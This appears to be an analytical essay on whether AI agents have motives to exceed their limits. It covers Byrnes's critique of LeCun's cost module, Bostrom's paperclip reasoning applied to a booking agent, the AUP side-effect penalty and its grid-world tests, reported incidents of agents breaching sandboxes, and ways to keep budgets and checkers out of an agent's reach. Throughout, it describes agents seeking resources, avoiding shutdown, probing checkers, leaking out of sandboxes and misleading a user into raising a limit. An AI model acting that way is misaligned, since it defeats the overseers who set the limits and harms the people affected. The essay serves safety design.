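Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that LeCun's 2022 proposal doesn't explain how to write the costs. The designer fixes part of the cost module, and learning can't change it. This part calculates a single number for the agent's "discomfort", which the agent tries to keep low over the long run. LeCun's examples of what might affect the number include hunger, pain, curiosity, pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain.

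Byrnes argues that the first three drives would work against human control. An agent penalized for a low battery might predict that people won't always recharge it, and would then benefit from securing its own power supply. Removing them wouldn't be enough. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives an agent similar reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

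The drives that are supposed to make the agent kind have a different problem. The paper doesn't say how to build them, so Byrnes suggests a method. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network would learn to predict these ratings, and the designer would then freeze it and put it in the cost module. An agent built this way could get an excellent score by keeping people drugged so that they constantly praised it.

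Byrnes claims only that the design gives no strong reason to expect the agent not to do this. The frozen network has to rate situations unlike any that people labelled. A second network, the critic, has to predict future costs in situations unlike any the agent has experienced. The planner searches for plans that score well, so it tends to find plans that exploit errors in both networks.

One commenter replied that the cost module would receive the world model's internal description of a scene, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might help the first network, but it would make the labelling harder, because people would have to interpret that description. The description would also change as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed the same. Another commenter proposed making the world model learn slowly enough for people and monitoring programs to keep up, perhaps changing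 little over five years. This would give up much of the quick adaptation that LeCun considers the essence of intelligence. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes.

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on a drive to dominate, which LeCun has separately argued intelligence alone doesn't create. The agent in the battery example seeks control only to keep its battery charged. A better defence is that many useful agents can work without hunger or curiosity. The 2026 slides show a task and guardrails, which are all a booking agent needs. Such a design avoids Byrnes's first problem if the task itself gives the agent no reason to seek more resources.

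### Whether a modest task removes the motive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a modest task can give an agent a reason to exceed its limits. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of his book, summarises his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become more certain that there are ten, and if nothing else matters to it, doing so is always better than stopping.

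The same reasoning applies to the booking agent. Suppose that a successful trip is worth $1,000 to the traveller and that, after the last confirmation, there is a 1% chance of an undetected error. Each further check finds half of the remaining errors in time to fix them. The first check is then worth $5, the second $2.50, the third $1.25 and the fourth about 63 cents. If a check costs $1, the agent should make three and stop. If checks cost nothing, it should never stop, because even the hundredth has a tiny value.

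More computers would let the agent run more checks, and a person could prevent those checks by switching it off. Bostrom therefore concludes that a superintelligent agent with almost any goal would often have reason to acquire resources without limit and remove threats to itself. In his example of the modest goal, he assumes that further action has no relevant downside for the agent.

Other philosophers doubt that the argument is this general. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the claim that power is useful for so many goals that AI agents will tend to seek it. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring resources first would delay the milk, but the agent could still acquire them after the delivery to make sure that it had really delivered the milk. A goal with a deadline, such as delivering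 the milk within ten minutes, avoids this because nothing the agent does after the deadline can change whether it succeeded.

Bostrom's argument needs several premises. The agent must value every increase in certainty, be able to continue, and bear no cost for doing so. To justify long investments, it must also look far enough ahead to benefit from them. Each common limit removes only some of these premises:

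| Limit | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A price for every action | The incentive to repeat checks forever | Harm to other people that the price doesn't include |
| A hard budget | The ability to continue with the resources it counts | The benefit of having more, and effects that nobody counts |
| A short horizon | The value of investments that pay off later | Harm within the horizon |
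| A deadline | Any benefit from acting afterwards | Any benefit from extreme measures beforehand |
| Stopping at 95% certainty | The benefit of further certainty | Extreme plans that also reach 95% |

A hard budget makes additional resources more valuable, because the agent has fewer to work with. If the booking agent has a 90% chance of success with its remaining calls and would have a 97% chance with five more, getting around the counter to make those five calls would raise its chance of success by seven percentage points. The counter works if the agent can't get around it, but the agent still has a reason to try.

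A short horizon removes the benefit of slow investments only if the plan's score ignores what happens after the horizon. If the score includes a terminal value that rises with money or computing power, even a one-step plan can favour acquiring them. A terminal safe set doesn't create this incentive, because it only separates acceptable final states from unacceptable ones.

An agent that stops at 95% certainty can choose a simple plan but doesn't have to. A plan that takes over the hotel's reservation system might also have a 95% chance of success. The designer can tell the agent to choose the plan that uses the fewest resources among those that reach 95%, but this again covers only the resources that somebody counts. The agent's own estimate can't be the only test, since it might reach 95% because of an error.

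Effects that the budget doesn't count are a problem even when the agent isn't powerful. One tool call can send an email to one person or to 10,000. A booking agent with spare calls might hold rooms at five hotels in case one fell through. If the rooms are free to cancel and payable on arrival, spending and exposure stay at zero, but four other travellers can't get a room. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, one participant proposed telling the agent to make ten paperclips and otherwise leave the world as it was. A designer would then have to define what counts as leaving the world as it was, because any action changes something.

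### A price on side effects

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, propose a definition that doesn't require a list of bad effects. Their method, AUP, gives the agent several extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well the agent could achieve them.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could expect for extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal, with later rewards counting for less. If ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

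penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for its real task and λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose that there are two extra goals, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes these values to 9 and 7 has a penalty of 2, and with λ = 0.67 it reduces the agent's reward by 0.08. An irreversible action that lowers them to 4 and 1 has a penalty of 11 and costs 0.46.

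The AUP formula penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Acquiring money or computing power would help with most goals, so it incurs a penalty even if it harms nobody. Avoiding a shutdown is also penalised, because an agent that is switched off can't achieve anything. AUP therefore directly targets the motive in Bostrom's argument, whereas a budget limits only the resources an agent can use to act on it.

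Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, giving the agent at most 20 steps in each. In the first three, the agent should reach a goal without getting a crate stuck in a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch, respectively. In the fourth, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and shouldn't put it back. In the fifth, it shouldn't stop a pallet that is on its way to a person. The extra goals were random, and the agent wasn't told which effects counted as bad.

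| Version | Tests failed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch | The agent takes the direct route to its goal |
| Full AUP | None | – |
| Penalty for losses only | Off-switch | Avoiding shutdown isn't a loss |
| Comparison with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet | The pallet's normal movement counts as a change, so the agent stops it |
| Comparison with never having acted | Vase | The vase would have broken, so the agent puts it back |
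| Comparison of single steps | Off-switch | Waiting one step still leaves time to disable it |

AUP's results depend heavily on the baseline, the situation with which it compares an action. The full version uses what would happen if the agent did nothing from that moment on. This avoids the failures with the vase and the pallet, but it makes all earlier changes part of the baseline. It also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, whereas the booking agent may miss the hotel's cancellation deadline by doing nothing.

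Effects that unfold over many steps are harder to handle. In the off-switch test, the agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it waits on the first, it can still act on the second, so the formula counts the difference between acting now and waiting as only one step of activity. Suppose an extra goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and each later point counts for 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch is then worth 250 points compared with being switched off, but the penalty is only 1. The full version corrects this by simulating several steps. It compares disabling the switch and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout, which ends in a shutdown.

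The simulation covered only nine steps and used a perfect world model. It would miss a damaging effect that first appears on the tenth step. An agent could also spread a large change over many small actions, each compared with a baseline that already includes the effects of the earlier ones. Adding the penalties to a running total would help only if each step's penalty reflected its share of the eventual change.

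AUP also subtracts a penalty from the reward instead of setting a hard limit. Reaching the goal ends the run and reduces every extra goal's value to zero, which makes the penalty exactly λ. With a task reward of 1, the agent finishes when λ is 0.67 but never when λ is above 1. With a task reward of 10, it would finish even with λ slightly above 1, despite losing the ability to achieve any extra goal. The designer therefore has to adjust λ whenever the size of the reward changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal methods to set λ during operation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Because that limit applies to an average, a single run could still go badly wrong.

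Later tests used SafeLife, a set of larger environments based on the Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow or die by fixed rules, and one disturbance can spread widely. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) concluded that AUP and similar methods needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used AUP on four SafeLife tasks with only one random extra goal. The agent completed its tasks with modest extra effort and avoided many side effects, but not all.

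This is good evidence that a penalty can protect things the designer never listed. But the grid worlds and SafeLife are simulations in which researchers can measure every side effect and the agent can practise many times. For an LLM agent on the web, nobody knows how to calculate Qᵢ accurately, and there is little agreement on which extra goals would be suitable. A designer can still use the underlying idea by counting changes that reduce other people's options, such as files deleted, rooms held and messages sent.

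### Agents that went past their limits

AI agents have already exceeded their limits without being superintelligent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

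OpenAI's long-running internal model, which sometimes found ways around its restrictions, is a less dramatic case. In both cases, continuing past a limit appeared useful for the assigned task, and neither shows that the agents wanted resources or power for their own sake.

LeCun draws a more reassuring conclusion from this year's incidents with rogue agents, which he discussed in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, he blamed leaky sandboxes, meaning closed environments that didn't fully contain the agents. Better containment could well have prevented the break-in, but a leak doesn't explain why the agents used it. The incidents also don't test LeCun's own proposal, because LLM agents don't plan under the kind of built-in guardrails he describes.

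### Keeping the account and the checker out of reach

A designer who can't rule out that an agent has a motive to exceed a limit has to make it unable to do so. The agent must not be able to change the running total, the limit, the checker's rules, the evidence the checker reads, or the passwords and permissions that control them. Running the budget program separately isn't enough if the agent can edit the program's settings or restart it with a new balance.

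The card company keeps the balance on the booking agent's prepaid card, so the agent can't alter it directly. But if the agent also has the password to the traveller's bank account, it can add money to the card and exceed the $1,000 limit. A designer should therefore look for combinations of permitted actions that could change a limit, as well as single actions that could.

The Hugging Face case suggests the agent shouldn't be able to study the checker freely either. An agent that can read the checker's code can search for wrong results that pass, just as one with unlimited retries can. But hiding everything about the checker would make honest mistakes harder to correct, because the agent needs to learn why its work was rejected. A reasonable compromise is to return a short reason for each rejection, limit the number of attempts and keep some of the tests secret.

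This separation is difficult to apply to AUP. An outside program can count payments without predicting anything, but to calculate the AUP penalty it would need its own world model and estimates of what the agent could achieve. If it used the agent's model and estimates instead, the agent would in effect be setting its own penalty.

Even complete separation leaves the agent with a reason to exceed its limits, and any effects the budget doesn't count remain uncounted. Separation also depends on the security of ordinary software, so a barrier that contains one agent may not contain a more capable one. Designers need to test the barrier again with each new model, in an environment where a failure can't affect real systems.

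It is harder to keep the agent from influencing people, since somebody must be able to raise a limit that is too low. An agent that can't edit the exposure cap can still ask the traveller to raise it, and it might describe a non-refundable booking as a bargain without mentioning the risk. The budget program should therefore show the traveller its own figures with the request, in this case that the booking would save $220 but increase the loss from cancelling from $160 to $730.
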